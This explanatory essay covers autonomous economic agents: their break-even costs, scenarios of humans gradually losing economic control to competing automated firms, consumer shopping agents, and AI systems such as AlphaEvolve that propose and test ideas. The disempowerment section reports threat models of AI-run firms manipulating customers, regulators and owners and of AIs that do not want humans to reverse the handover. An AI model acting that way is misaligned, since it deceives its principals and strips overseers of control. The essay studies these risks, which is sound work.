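# Autonomous economic agents that nobody set out to build, and the prospect of human economic irrelevance

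## What an autonomous economic agent is

An autonomous economic agent is an AI system that earns and spends money in pursuit of a goal, with little human involvement. More generally, an *agent* is any AI system that takes many steps towards a goal using tools such as a browser, email or a bank account. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Could software find a business idea, carry it out, keep the proceeds and repeat the process? If so, would people still matter to the economy?

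Agents that can attempt this are recent. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Hadfield and Koh expected the instructions people give to agents to become ever more general. Their example came from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, who in 2023 proposed telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. By 2026 experimenters were giving such instructions with real money. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven AI models a computer and $300 each, with the prompt "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

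### The loop and what people still put into it

A business that learns from its results runs a *discovery-execution loop*, in which it proposes an idea, carries it out, measures the result and uses the result to choose the next idea. When money is included, the loop has four stages.

*Discovery* means finding something worth doing. In the Bottleneck Labs test, the model Grok 4.5 settled on rewriting job seekers' résumés. *Execution* means doing it. Grok set up a service called ApplyBoost and emailed people who had posted in a public hiring thread. *Value capture* means turning a useful result into income that someone or something controls. Plenty of useful work produces no income. Another model in the test audited a programmer's code for free, and the programmer praised the audit in public. *Reinvestment* means spending the income on the next round, such as on advertising or more *compute*,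 the processing capacity that AI models run on.

People may still supply something at every stage.

| Stage | What a human may still supply |
|---|---|
| Discovery | The goal, and any limits on how to reach it |
| Execution | Approval of risky steps; physical labour such as deliveries and repairs |
| Value capture | Legal title: the company, the bank account, the name on the contract |
| Reinvestment | Starting capital for the first round; approval of large spending later |

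A *closed loop* is one in which no step waits for a human. A principal can supply the goal and starting capital once and then leave, so those contributions don't prevent the loop from closing. The loop stays open for as long as somebody insists on approving the agent's actions. Physical labour is harder to classify, because agents can now hire people for errands through websites. A loop that relies on such errands does wait for a human, but the agent can replace one courier with another, and the courier has no say in what the business does.

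Legal title is the human contribution that is hardest to replace with software. Firms must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, and few people would sign a contract with an unregistered firm. Hadfield and Koh point out that no equivalent register exists for AI agents. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, each with a fixed budget and no assigned task. The researchers did not direct the agents' daily behaviour, and they reported that an agent earned a first income from an outside source. But people repaired the failures and created the accounts, since an agent cannot obtain an identity, a wallet or legal standing by itself.

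### The break-even condition

A loop that does not pay for itself needs a sponsor, and the sponsor can stop paying. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper on agents that might fund their own operation, put the threshold like this:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

*R* is revenue over a chosen period, such as a week, and *E[R]* is its expected value, the average of the possible revenues weighted by their probabilities. The right-hand side is the sum of the running costs for the same period.

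A hypothetical agent checks small firms' websites for features that blind visitors cannot use and sells each firm a report for $25. In one week, it sells 24 reports.

| Term | What it covers | The invented week |
|---|---|---|
| R | Revenue | $600 |
| C_tool | Outside tools and services | $60 |
| C_cloud | Rented computers and storage | $20 |
| C_tx | Fees for moving money | $20 |
| C_inf | Inference: running the AI model itself | $432 |
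| C_retry | Work wasted on failed attempts | $108 |

If the principal pays the model bill separately, the agent's bank account shows a gain of $500, and the business looks excellent. The model bill depends on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported a price of $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output for two of the strongest models on sale. If each report takes 2 million tokens of input and 50,000 of output, it costs $16 plus $2, or $18. The week's 24 reports then cost $432, which leaves $68 of the $500. Six more attempts break down near the end and also cost $18 each, which turns the $68 gain into a $40 loss.

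An agent typically reads far more tokens than it writes, because it rereads the record of its earlier steps each time it takes a new one. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents consumed 274 million tokens of input and produced 7.2 million of output. They spent about $2,800 on model calls and $360 on everything else, and earned no revenue from customers.

Small changes in price can reverse the result. At the $10 and $50 that Anthropic charged for the previous generation, the invented agent would have lost $175. If prices fell by a further fifth, it would make $68. These figures ignore the discounts that providers offer on repeated input, which would help the agent. Its abilities are the same in each case, so an agent that loses money this year may cover its costs next year simply because the supplier has cut its prices.

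A bank balance is therefore a poor measure of profit. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which models run a simulated vending machine for a year, ranks them by final balance and charts the cost of running the models separately. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output, which cost $2,400 to $4,000 at Franzen's price, before counting any input. Andon Labs also started fifteen real businesses for its *Make Me a Million-Bench*. All of them lost money even before counting compute, which the published losses leave out, as Faisal (2026) pointed out in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*.

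An agent also has to pay its running costs when it has nothing to do. Early in the OpenLife project, the software woke one agent every five minutes. Each waking cost a few cents, and overnight the agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep.

The less capital an AI trader starts with, the higher the return it needs to cover the cost of its model. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI systems that trade in financial markets, estimates the yearly model bill by multiplying trading days by decisions per day by the cost of each request. With 250 days, 100 decisions a day and 50 cents a request, the bill is $12,500. A $50,000 account would have to return 25% a year to cover that, while a $5 million account would need 0.25%.

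Capital also gives an agent time to find work. Imagine an agent that costs $100 a week to run and has a one-in-ten chance each week of landing a $1,500 job. Its expected revenue is $150 a week, so it comfortably meets the condition. But if it starts with $500, it can run for only five weeks without a job, so it has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of going broke before it lands one.

The condition suits a business that sells digital services, but it has no separate term for stock, wages, advertising, refunds or tax. An agent that only breaks even can carry on but has nothing to reinvest, so growth requires a surplus.

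### Three meanings of "without explicit intent"

People who worry that an autonomous economy could arise without anyone intending it may have quite different things in mind.

*Unplanned handover* happens when many separate decisions to automate combine to remove humans from control, though no one chose that outcome. For example, to save money, a retailer's buying, pricing and refunds departments might each stop checking their agents' work, and a year later nobody at the company decides what it sells.

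*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that firms will deploy work nobody has verified. It describes a "sandwich" in which humans set the aim, machines do the work, and humans check the result and take responsibility for it. The cost of the machine work keeps falling, but the cost of checking falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. At some point a firm does better by skipping the check, particularly if outsiders bear part of the damage when something goes wrong. Automation also removes the junior jobs in which people learn enough to become checkers. The argument is theoretical and depends on checking remaining a human job. The paper considers having AI check AI but rejects it because the two may share blind spots, which would create false confidence. If machine checking does become reliable, there is less reason to expect firms to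 deploy unverified work, but more reason to expect them to stop using human checkers.

*Uninstructed behaviour* is anything an agent does to serve its goal without being told to do it. For example, the pricing programs of two petrol stations, each set to maximise profit, settle on a high price that neither owner asked for.

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) looked for such conduct in 25-day simulations with six agents each. The agents paid a daily charge in "energy" and could earn more by solving a limited supply of tasks. They had tools for messages, transfers and elections, but no instructions on how to deal with one another. In the twelve main runs they made 86 transfers, some of them loans, and a few traded votes for access to work. In four other runs, agents could keep acting after their energy ran out, and they made one transfer, compared with 41 in matched runs. Nobody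 prescribed the lending, but it depended heavily on the experimenters' rule that running out of energy put an agent out of action.

An agent is in *ownerless operation* when it keeps running on its own income after its principal has left or lost control. For example, a translation service that pays its own server bills could keep taking orders after the programmer who set it up dies.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. The petrol stations still have owners, who keep the extra profit and could switch the programs off at any time. A company can hand every decision to agents that follow their instructions exactly, so an unplanned handover can happen without the software doing anything surprising. Ownerless operation can also begin deliberately. Qu and colleagues expect some developers to release self-funding agents as experiments.

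### Income, leverage and purpose

*Economic irrelevance* is a state in which human work adds little or nothing to output, so others lose little by doing without it. This definition concerns production and leaves open how people would be affected. The phrase "human irrelevance" can refer to a loss of income, leverage or purpose.

Loss of income is the most familiar form of economic irrelevance. Hadfield and Koh describe an extreme case, a 2023 model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some machines make more than one copy of themselves, and the market does not perfectly separate them from the rest. They spread until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends on the market's imperfect sorting. In a less extreme case, people whose work had become worthless could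 still live on shares, savings or payments from the state.

*Leverage* is the influence people have because others need their work, taxes or cooperation. Its loss would not show up in output figures. Catalini and colleagues use "Hollow Economy" to mean a future in which measured output grows explosively while human agency decays.

Purpose is the sense that one's effort is useful to somebody. It often comes with a job, but a wage does not guarantee it, and many people find it in unpaid work.

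Three hypothetical examples show how each loss can occur alone. In the first, a programmer maintains free software that thousands of companies rely on, and the foundation that paid her ends its grant. She loses her income, but the companies still need her work and she still thinks it is worth doing.

A man lives in a country where automated firms fund a generous payment to every citizen, and he spends his days teaching children to play the violin. He has money and a purpose. But he has no leverage, because the government does not need his taxes and no industry would be disrupted if he went on strike.

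Suppose the law requires a human accountant to sign a company's accounts. An agent prepares them, and the accountant has not found an error in years. She knows that her work adds nothing, but she still has a good salary, and she still has leverage because the filing would stop if she refused to sign.

One loss can also lead to another. The government can stop the violin teacher's payment whenever it chooses, and he would have nothing to withhold in return.

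## The scenario of an economy that automates itself through competition

People could become economically irrelevant through a long series of ordinary business decisions, each of which makes sense to the firm that makes it. Several writers have described this path since 2016. They disagree about what exactly goes wrong, but in all their accounts the main cause is competition between firms, and no rogue machine or conspiracy is needed. Firms could hand a whole economy over to machines without anyone planning it.

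### Five accounts

*Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software, and an automated fund buys the shares. The batteries now go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The company is as profitable as ever, but it no longer serves any purpose outside business.

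In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI will make it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as profit, than the things they actually care about. In his scenario, a firm at first raises its profit by serving customers well, but as its software improves, it can earn more by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. People do get richer for a while, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

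In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, also an AI safety researcher, tells several versions of a story about companies automating. In the first, they automate management before engineering. In another they start with engineering, and in a third the banks automate to keep up with their customers. Every version ends with a "production web" of companies that supply one another with materials, buildings, power and machines, and need nothing from outside. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that reaches the same result whoever carries out the steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Competition has a similar effect on firms, because a company that declines to automate falls behind competitors that do.

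Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended the argument from the economy to culture and government. They argue that all three have served people fairly well because they could not run without people. American consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and workers receive about 60% of its income. If AI takes over the work, both shares could fall. In what the paper calls "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than today but direct an ever smaller share of economic activity. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to afford necessities because automated firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

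*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, classifies the markets in which agents might trade. A market is *intentional* if somebody designed it and *emergent* if it grew out of many people adopting agents. It is *permeable* if events inside it can affect the ordinary economy and vice versa, and *impermeable* if they cannot. The examples in this table are invented.

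| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Shopping agents that people adopt one by one and that pay ordinary shops | Agents that trade mainly with one another because dealing with people is slow |
| Intentional | A supervised trial in which agents buy from real shops | A sealed test market with play money |

Tomašev and colleagues expect an emergent and permeable agent economy unless people act to prevent it. No single firm or government controls how permeable it is, so changing that would take coordination. They cite as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden stock market collapse that researchers have linked to automated trading. In a permeable agent economy, a similar crash could spread to ordinary businesses. A separate currency for agents might contain the damage, but a completely sealed market would be useless because nothing in it could reach people.

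Critch's production web fits this scheme awkwardly because it still harms people after it stops depending on them. Its companies don't need to buy anything from people, so it is almost sealed off from trade with them. Yet by the end of his scenario, it has used up so much farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans cannot survive.

### What each step requires

Suppose the battery maker automates its invoicing to save money. It succeeds only if the software's full cost, including the cost of checking its work, stays below the lowest pay the clerks would accept to keep their jobs (the section on working horses deals with wages). Kulveit and colleagues list several reasons why this comparison will tend to favour machines. A company can copy a trained AI system but has to train each new employee. Employers pay social contributions and follow safety rules for people, but have few such obligations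 for software. Also, if students expect software to do the accounts soon, fewer will study accounting, so in ten years human accountants will be harder to find.

Next the company automates its management. This requires software that makes good decisions even when the results are slow and hard to measure. A price change shows its effect within a week, but it takes years to learn whether a new factory was a good idea. The company is therefore likely to automate purchasing and pricing before strategy. Christiano's worry is most pressing here, since software that learns from measurable results may learn to improve the measured numbers rather than the results they are meant to track.

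Then automated firms begin to trade mostly with one another. This is the most demanding step, because it needs robots as well as software. Critch's web includes mining, construction, utilities and factories that can build almost anything. It must also produce every essential input. If the robots need a lubricant that only a human-run plant in Ohio can make, the automated firms must keep buying from that plant until they find a substitute, which gives the people there considerable leverage.

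In this scenario, competition eliminates the owners who insist on human control. Suppose two companies sell batteries for $100 each. One spends $95 per battery, and the other spends $97 because it pays people to approve its software's decisions. Both are profitable until the first cuts its price to $96. To match that price, the second must either lose $1 on every battery or dismiss those people. Critch describes a world in which every company faces this choice.

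The example assumes that the approvals are worth less than $2 a battery to the company. If unchecked software makes mistakes that cost $3 a battery, the firm that keeps the approvals has lower costs. The argument also assumes that rivals are free to skip the checks, that customers will not pay extra for human oversight, and that the market is competitive. A firm with a valuable patent faces less competition and can afford to keep its approvers.

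Finally, output shifts towards what firms and machines buy. More steel goes into mining equipment and less into family cars. This happens only if the automated firms' profits go into further expansion rather than to people who spend them.

The scenario also requires AI to improve enough to outcompete human managers in nearly every industry, but not so abruptly that a single system or company takes control first. Alexander himself did not expect the scenario to happen, because he thought a superintelligent system would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress.

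### Does an economy need human customers?

A reader named Graeme objected in the first comment under Alexander's essay that firms sell to people, and that people who have lost their wages cannot buy much. Graeme could imagine robot managers and robot investors, but doubted that anything could replace the consumer.

In February 2026 the financial research firm Citrini Research alarmed Wall Street with a story based on the same idea. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by James van Geelen and Alap Shah, is written as a memo from June 2028 and is explicitly a scenario, not a prediction. In it, AI works as well as its makers hoped, companies dismiss highly paid staff, unemployment reaches 10.2%, and American share prices fall 38% from their peak. Van Geelen and Shah call the extra output "Ghost GDP" because it appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy.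 Brady (2026), in a newsletter for executives, described the premise as AI that is "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand".

Critics were scathing about the economics. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities wrote a reply mockingly titled *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarized it as an accusation that the authors did not understand macroeconomic fundamentals.

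Basic accounting counts against a lasting Ghost GDP. Whatever a firm sells is somebody's purchase, and the money it receives becomes somebody's income. If profits replace wages, the people or firms that receive the profits have to spend them. Otherwise goods go unsold, firms cut production, and the output disappears from the accounts too. Citrini and Critch make rival predictions about what happens when wages vanish. Citrini's firms get into trouble because consumers stop buying, while Critch's firms manage without consumers by buying from one another.

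A hypothetical economy illustrates what decides between them. It has no government or foreign trade and produces 100 units a year. Workers earn 60 and spend all of it. Owners earn 40, consume 10 and invest 30. That investment is just enough to replace the tenth of the economy's 300 units of machinery that wears out each year. Machines then take over all the work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
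| Wages | 60 | 0 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 100 |
| Workers' consumption | 60 | 0 |
| Owners' consumption | 10 | 10 |
| Total consumption | 70 | 10 |
| Investment | 30 | 90 |
| Output | 100 | 100 |

Total output is the same and all of it sells, but the bakeries that served the workers have closed and the firms that make machinery have tripled their sales. Someone who looked only at total output would not see this change.

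But the owners have to invest the extra 60. If they leave it in the bank and nobody borrows it, total sales are 10 of consumption and 30 of investment, and output falls towards 40. Even owners who are eager to invest need time, because an economy can't quickly replace bakeries with steel mills. Citrini's story is therefore more plausible as an account of a few bad years than of a permanent condition, and a government could soften those years by spending more.

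The new machinery must also produce something. Growth in the stock of machinery is

g = s × (Y/K) − d

where *s* is the share of output that goes into investment, *Y/K* is output per unit of machinery, and *d* is the fraction that wears out. Before the change, this is 0.3 × ⅓ − 0.1, or zero. Afterwards it is 0.9 × ⅓ − 0.1, or 20% a year. If output keeps pace with machinery, it rises to 120 the next year and 144 the year after. The owners still consume only a tenth of it, but after eleven years that tenth is more than the 70 units the entire population used to consume.

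Now suppose that energy or land runs short and output stays at 100 however many machines there are. Investment of 90 a year would enlarge the stock of machinery until it reached 900 units, when the owners would need all 90 to replace worn-out machines. They would have three times as much machinery as before but no more output, so they would have good reason to invest less and consume more. An economy can keep consumption at 10% of output for a long time only if it keeps growing, or if whoever controls the profits does not care about consuming them.

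Alexander worried about the second possibility. He imagined one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so the pair could expand for ever without a human customer. He then gave reasons to doubt that such a loop would form. The first companies must have sold to people, later companies sold to those companies, and no human investor would want to finance a pointless loop. He concluded that one could arise only by accident, perhaps through small deviations that add up over a hundred layers of suppliers. As a hint of this, he mentioned proposals for floating platforms midway between New York and London, whose only purpose would be to let financial traders act a fraction of a second sooner.

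The invented economy suggests that a loop of machines making machines could have a less accidental origin, because owners who want to be richer later have good reason to finance it. Nobody has to want the loop for its own sake, as long as each owner keeps postponing consumption for another year. A lack of human customers would therefore not stop the process by itself, but the process would depend on continued reinvestment and on enough energy, land and minerals to make reinvestment profitable.

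### Owners, governments and courts

Owners could presumably demand their money. Alexander thought that people would remain the shareholders of last resort, because the chain of ownership has to end with somebody, however many funds own other funds. One reply is that firms that pay their owners will lose to firms that reinvest everything, but this effect is easy to exaggerate. Suppose two firms of equal size both earn 10% a year on their capital. One reinvests all of it, while the other pays 1% of its capital to its human owners each year and grows by 9%. After fifty years, the paying firm's share of their combined capital has fallen from 50% to 39%, but its owners are much richer, because their yearly payment is 74 times as large as at the start.

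Christiano replies that owning shares may not give investors control. They may try to use the money from ever more profitable companies to change the world, while advisers manipulate them into believing that they are succeeding. In Critch's scenario, company boards similarly cannot tell whether their firms are serving humanity or only appeasing it. This is a more serious problem for owners who want the company to behave well than for those who want dividends, because anybody can check whether a payment has arrived. Ownership also doesn't protect people who own nothing, though Alexander hoped that governments and charities would give every citizen a few shares.

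It is also unclear why firms whose software obeys their shareholders would destroy the water those shareholders drink. Critch's firms run on objectives that nobody fully understands, which would explain it, but then the software is partly to blame, along with competition. Alternatively, each firm might do only a little of the damage and gain nothing by stopping alone, like factories that pollute a river. People have sometimes solved that problem with laws, so a lot depends on what governments can do.

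In the invented economy, a government could tax away 20 of the 100 units and give them to the former workers. The owners would still consume 10, leaving 70 for investment, and growth would fall from 20% to about 13% a year. After nine years, the same tax of a fifth of output would raise more than the 60 units the workers used to earn. A tax of 60 would replace their wages immediately, but it would leave only 30 for investment and end growth.

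After ten years, a rival country that taxed nothing would have an economy about 77% larger than the moderate country's. Christiano and Critch emphasise this difficulty. Christiano expects states that slow automation to fall behind economically and militarily. In Critch's scenario, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies can spend their growing profits on influencing the rules.

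The argument is strongest for firms that can move. Mines, power stations and large data centres stay where they are, and a company that wants to sell in a big country has to accept that country's conditions. States also sometimes agree on common rules. Still, the race makes it expensive for a country to act alone for decades, and gives governments a reason to act early. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Christiano imagined delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. He said humans could no longer undo the change by then, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that did not want them to. Even a government that can tax the machines may not want to pay people it no longer needs (see the section on oil states).

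Liability law could also keep people in their jobs, because somebody has to answer for mistakes. A battery manufacturer, for example, may decide that a human safety inspector is cheaper than a lawsuit over a fire. In Critch's story, the courts are little help because the production web sells so many good things so cheaply that nobody can show harm. Showing harm is especially hard under the consumer welfare standard, by which American courts judge monopolies mainly by their effect on consumers. This seems right for diffuse harms, such as a gradual loss of human control over industry, but wrong for fires, since a burned customer can sue however little the battery cost.

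The more basic limitation is that the law usually requires a company to pay for damage but does not require a person to make its decisions. As software becomes more reliable, insurance may cost the manufacturer less than the inspector does. Liability will probably slow automation most in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are expensive and easy to trace. It will do little where the harm is small, delayed or spread over millions of people. Agents that hold their own money raise the separate legal question of whether a company needs human owners.

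### How much of their shopping people have delegated

The scenario is mostly about firms, but consumers have begun to delegate to agents too. In September 2026 Meta released Muse, an agent that books, buys and negotiates for its user, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. Within two weeks it topped Apple's App Store, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. More than 10 million people had used it by late October. Demand was so high that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to ask the payments company Stripe to raise its credit limits, Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*.

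OpenAI calls its equivalents Dots, and opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent that notices a price cut on a television its user has already bought, looks up the shop's refund policy and requests the difference once the user approves. Another helps build a website for a user's side business and then keeps looking for customers, so it is helping to earn money as well as spend it.

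People have let agents search for products much more readily than pay for them. In Britain, a user of Meta's Muse can ask it to find a gift, close the app and let the agent compare options. But Meta requires separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment system with a security check for every purchase, available at first only to American subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan.

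In the terms of the previous section, the purchasing loop is still open. How much that matters depends on how people handle the agent's requests for approval. They might make a decision by comparing the agent's choice with two others, or they might approve forty purchases a week without reading them, which would put them in much the same position as the accountant who signs accounts she no longer needs to check. Meta's and OpenAI's rules guarantee a scan or a tap, but they can't ensure that people think about the purchase first.

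Shops and customers are both limiting what AI agents can do. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Meta's Muse from its site almost immediately and that United Airlines announced restrictions on agents in November. These decisions make the agent economy less permeable, although no government ordered them and Amazon was presumably not trying to prevent flash crashes. Meta, by contrast, would gain from shops letting agents in, because it plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. OpenAI has published advice for businesses on how to avoid blocking agents.

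OpenAI also expects the approvals to become less frequent. Steele quotes its plan to let users delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, product category or time. A person could then allow an agent $400 a month for groceries and never be asked to approve a purchase. For most people, though, the $400 would still have to come from a wage.

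## AI systems that propose and test their own ideas

A company run by software would soon fall behind if it couldn't improve its products and find cheaper ways to make them. AI systems can already find such improvements in some fields. They have written better programs for Google's data centres, found a cheaper recipe for making a protein and solved open problems in mathematics. They generate many ideas and use a test to discard most of them, and so far people have chosen what the test measures.

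### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that improves computer programs by trial and error. Its user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that already solves it, and an *evaluator*, a piece of code that runs any proposed program and gives it a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It takes some of the better programs so far and puts them into a prompt.
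2. Google's Gemini language models write altered versions. A fast model supplies a wide range of ideas, and a stronger one supplies more considered ones.
3. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
4. Programs that work and score well go into a database, which supplies the examples for the next prompt.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the evaluator determining which survive. The search also needs variety, because the best program so far may not lead to better ones. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system therefore balances a program's score against how much it differs from the others, for example by evolving several separate populations.

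One of AlphaEvolve's early tasks was to improve how Borg, the software that runs Google's data centres, assigns jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while its processors are half idle, the spare processing capacity is wasted. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Google profits from the rule without selling anything, because it would otherwise have to buy that capacity.

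AlphaEvolve also made one routine in Gemini's training 23% faster. This cut total training time by 1%, which suggests that the routine had taken up only about a twentieth of it. AlphaEvolve has therefore slightly sped up the training of its own underlying models, but it would have to keep finding such speedups for the effect to build up. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%.

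A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's chips. Outside customers were also using it. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest AI models, and FM Logistic, a haulage and warehousing firm, improved its routes by 10.4%, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year. That saving is small in absolute terms, since a single long-distance lorry typically drives several times that distance in a year. At Google, even 0.7% is valuable because the company owns so many machines.

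People still set the goal and build the test. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July, and Beyer (2026) writes in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* that the customer provides a starting algorithm and the goals. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions, although Google DeepMind had said in 2025 that it could set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours. For example, if a haulier's evaluator rewards only short routes, the system may propose a timetable that leaves drivers no time to sleep, and somebody has to notice this and rewrite the evaluator.

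AlphaEvolve's method is easy to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Google's advantage therefore probably comes less from the search method than from owning data centres, chips and models that it can apply the results to.

### A laboratory run mostly by robots

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced a similar loop that used physical experiments. People chose the goal of making a standard fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible without living cells. The method mixes DNA, the contents of broken-open bacteria and many chemicals. Even small changes to the mixture can affect the yield in ways that are hard to predict.

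In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments on plastic plates with 384 small wells, with 78 mixtures tested four times on each plate. A program checked that the laboratory could carry out each design. Robots then mixed the ingredients, left them to react, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round. Over six rounds in six months, the project tested about 36,000 mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

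Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions that the robots followed. When GPT-5 wrote notes criticising the variation between supposedly identical wells, the staff changed the chemical stocks to make the robots' measurements more precise. They also bought chemicals that it suggested. Before the fourth round, they improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, gave GPT-5 a computer and internet access, and showed it the paper reporting the previous record. Results improved sharply in that round, but too much changed at once to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's ideas.

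The robots' test was also an imperfect guide to the final result. The winning mixture set the record in small tubes that the team tested by hand, where it produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre. In the robots' plates it produced only 0.29 grams per litre, probably because less oxygen reached it. When the researchers tried another of their best mixtures on twelve other proteins, it made six of them in amounts visible on a standard laboratory test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work still needed experienced operators.

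The $422 covers the ingredients but not the cost of the search. If the search had cost $1 million, a figure invented for illustration, the saving of $276 a gram would cover it only after 3.6 kilograms of protein had been made. Ginkgo Bioworks now sells the improved mixture, so any income from the discovery goes to a company rather than to the AI system. The researchers also published the recipe.

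### Papers written by AI

Some AI systems write scientific papers, whose quality is harder to measure than an amount of protein. In 2024 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist, which produced machine-learning papers for as little as $15 each, according to the German broadcaster DW. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, presents a more capable version that can write its own starting program instead of relying on one written by a human. It proposes ideas, discards those too similar to published work, codes and runs its experiments, and writes up the results. A second AI system then reviews the paper.

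To test the system with human reviewers, the researchers gave it the theme of a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. They picked the most promising results at each stage and submitted three papers without editing them. One scored 6, 7 and 6 and would probably have been accepted, but the researchers withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the researchers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. They also found that the system often produced weak ideas, faulty experiments and inaccurate citations.

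The automated reviewer is the weaker half of this loop. Lu and colleagues report that it is about as accurate as human reviewers, at 66% on a measure that gives equal weight to good and bad papers, but it accepts more bad papers and misses fewer good ones. On papers from 2025, it accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected, whereas human reviewers in an earlier experiment wrongly accepted 17%. Accepting bad papers is the worse mistake for a system that can write a paper for a few dollars. Given 1,000 papers of which 50 were good, a reviewer with these error rates would accept about 42 of the good ones and 494 of the others.

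UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) reports that Jeff Clune, one of the system's creators, hopes for communities of AI scientists that build on one another's discoveries. These communities would need a stricter reviewer to avoid building on errors. They would also need funding, because anybody can use published findings without paying.

### Mathematics in bulk

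Mathematical proofs can be checked much more strictly. In the computer language Lean, every step of a proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, so a program can check the whole proof. The program almost never accepts an incorrect proof, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the question mathematicians wanted to answer.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results by an internal model. The model's output would have cost about $2,000 at the company's prices, or about $200 per result. People and the model prepared the manuscripts together, and the model then translated each argument into Lean.

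Two months later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it published results on roughly one in eleven. Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) reports that each result took about as much computing power as three hours' use of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts. One had a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

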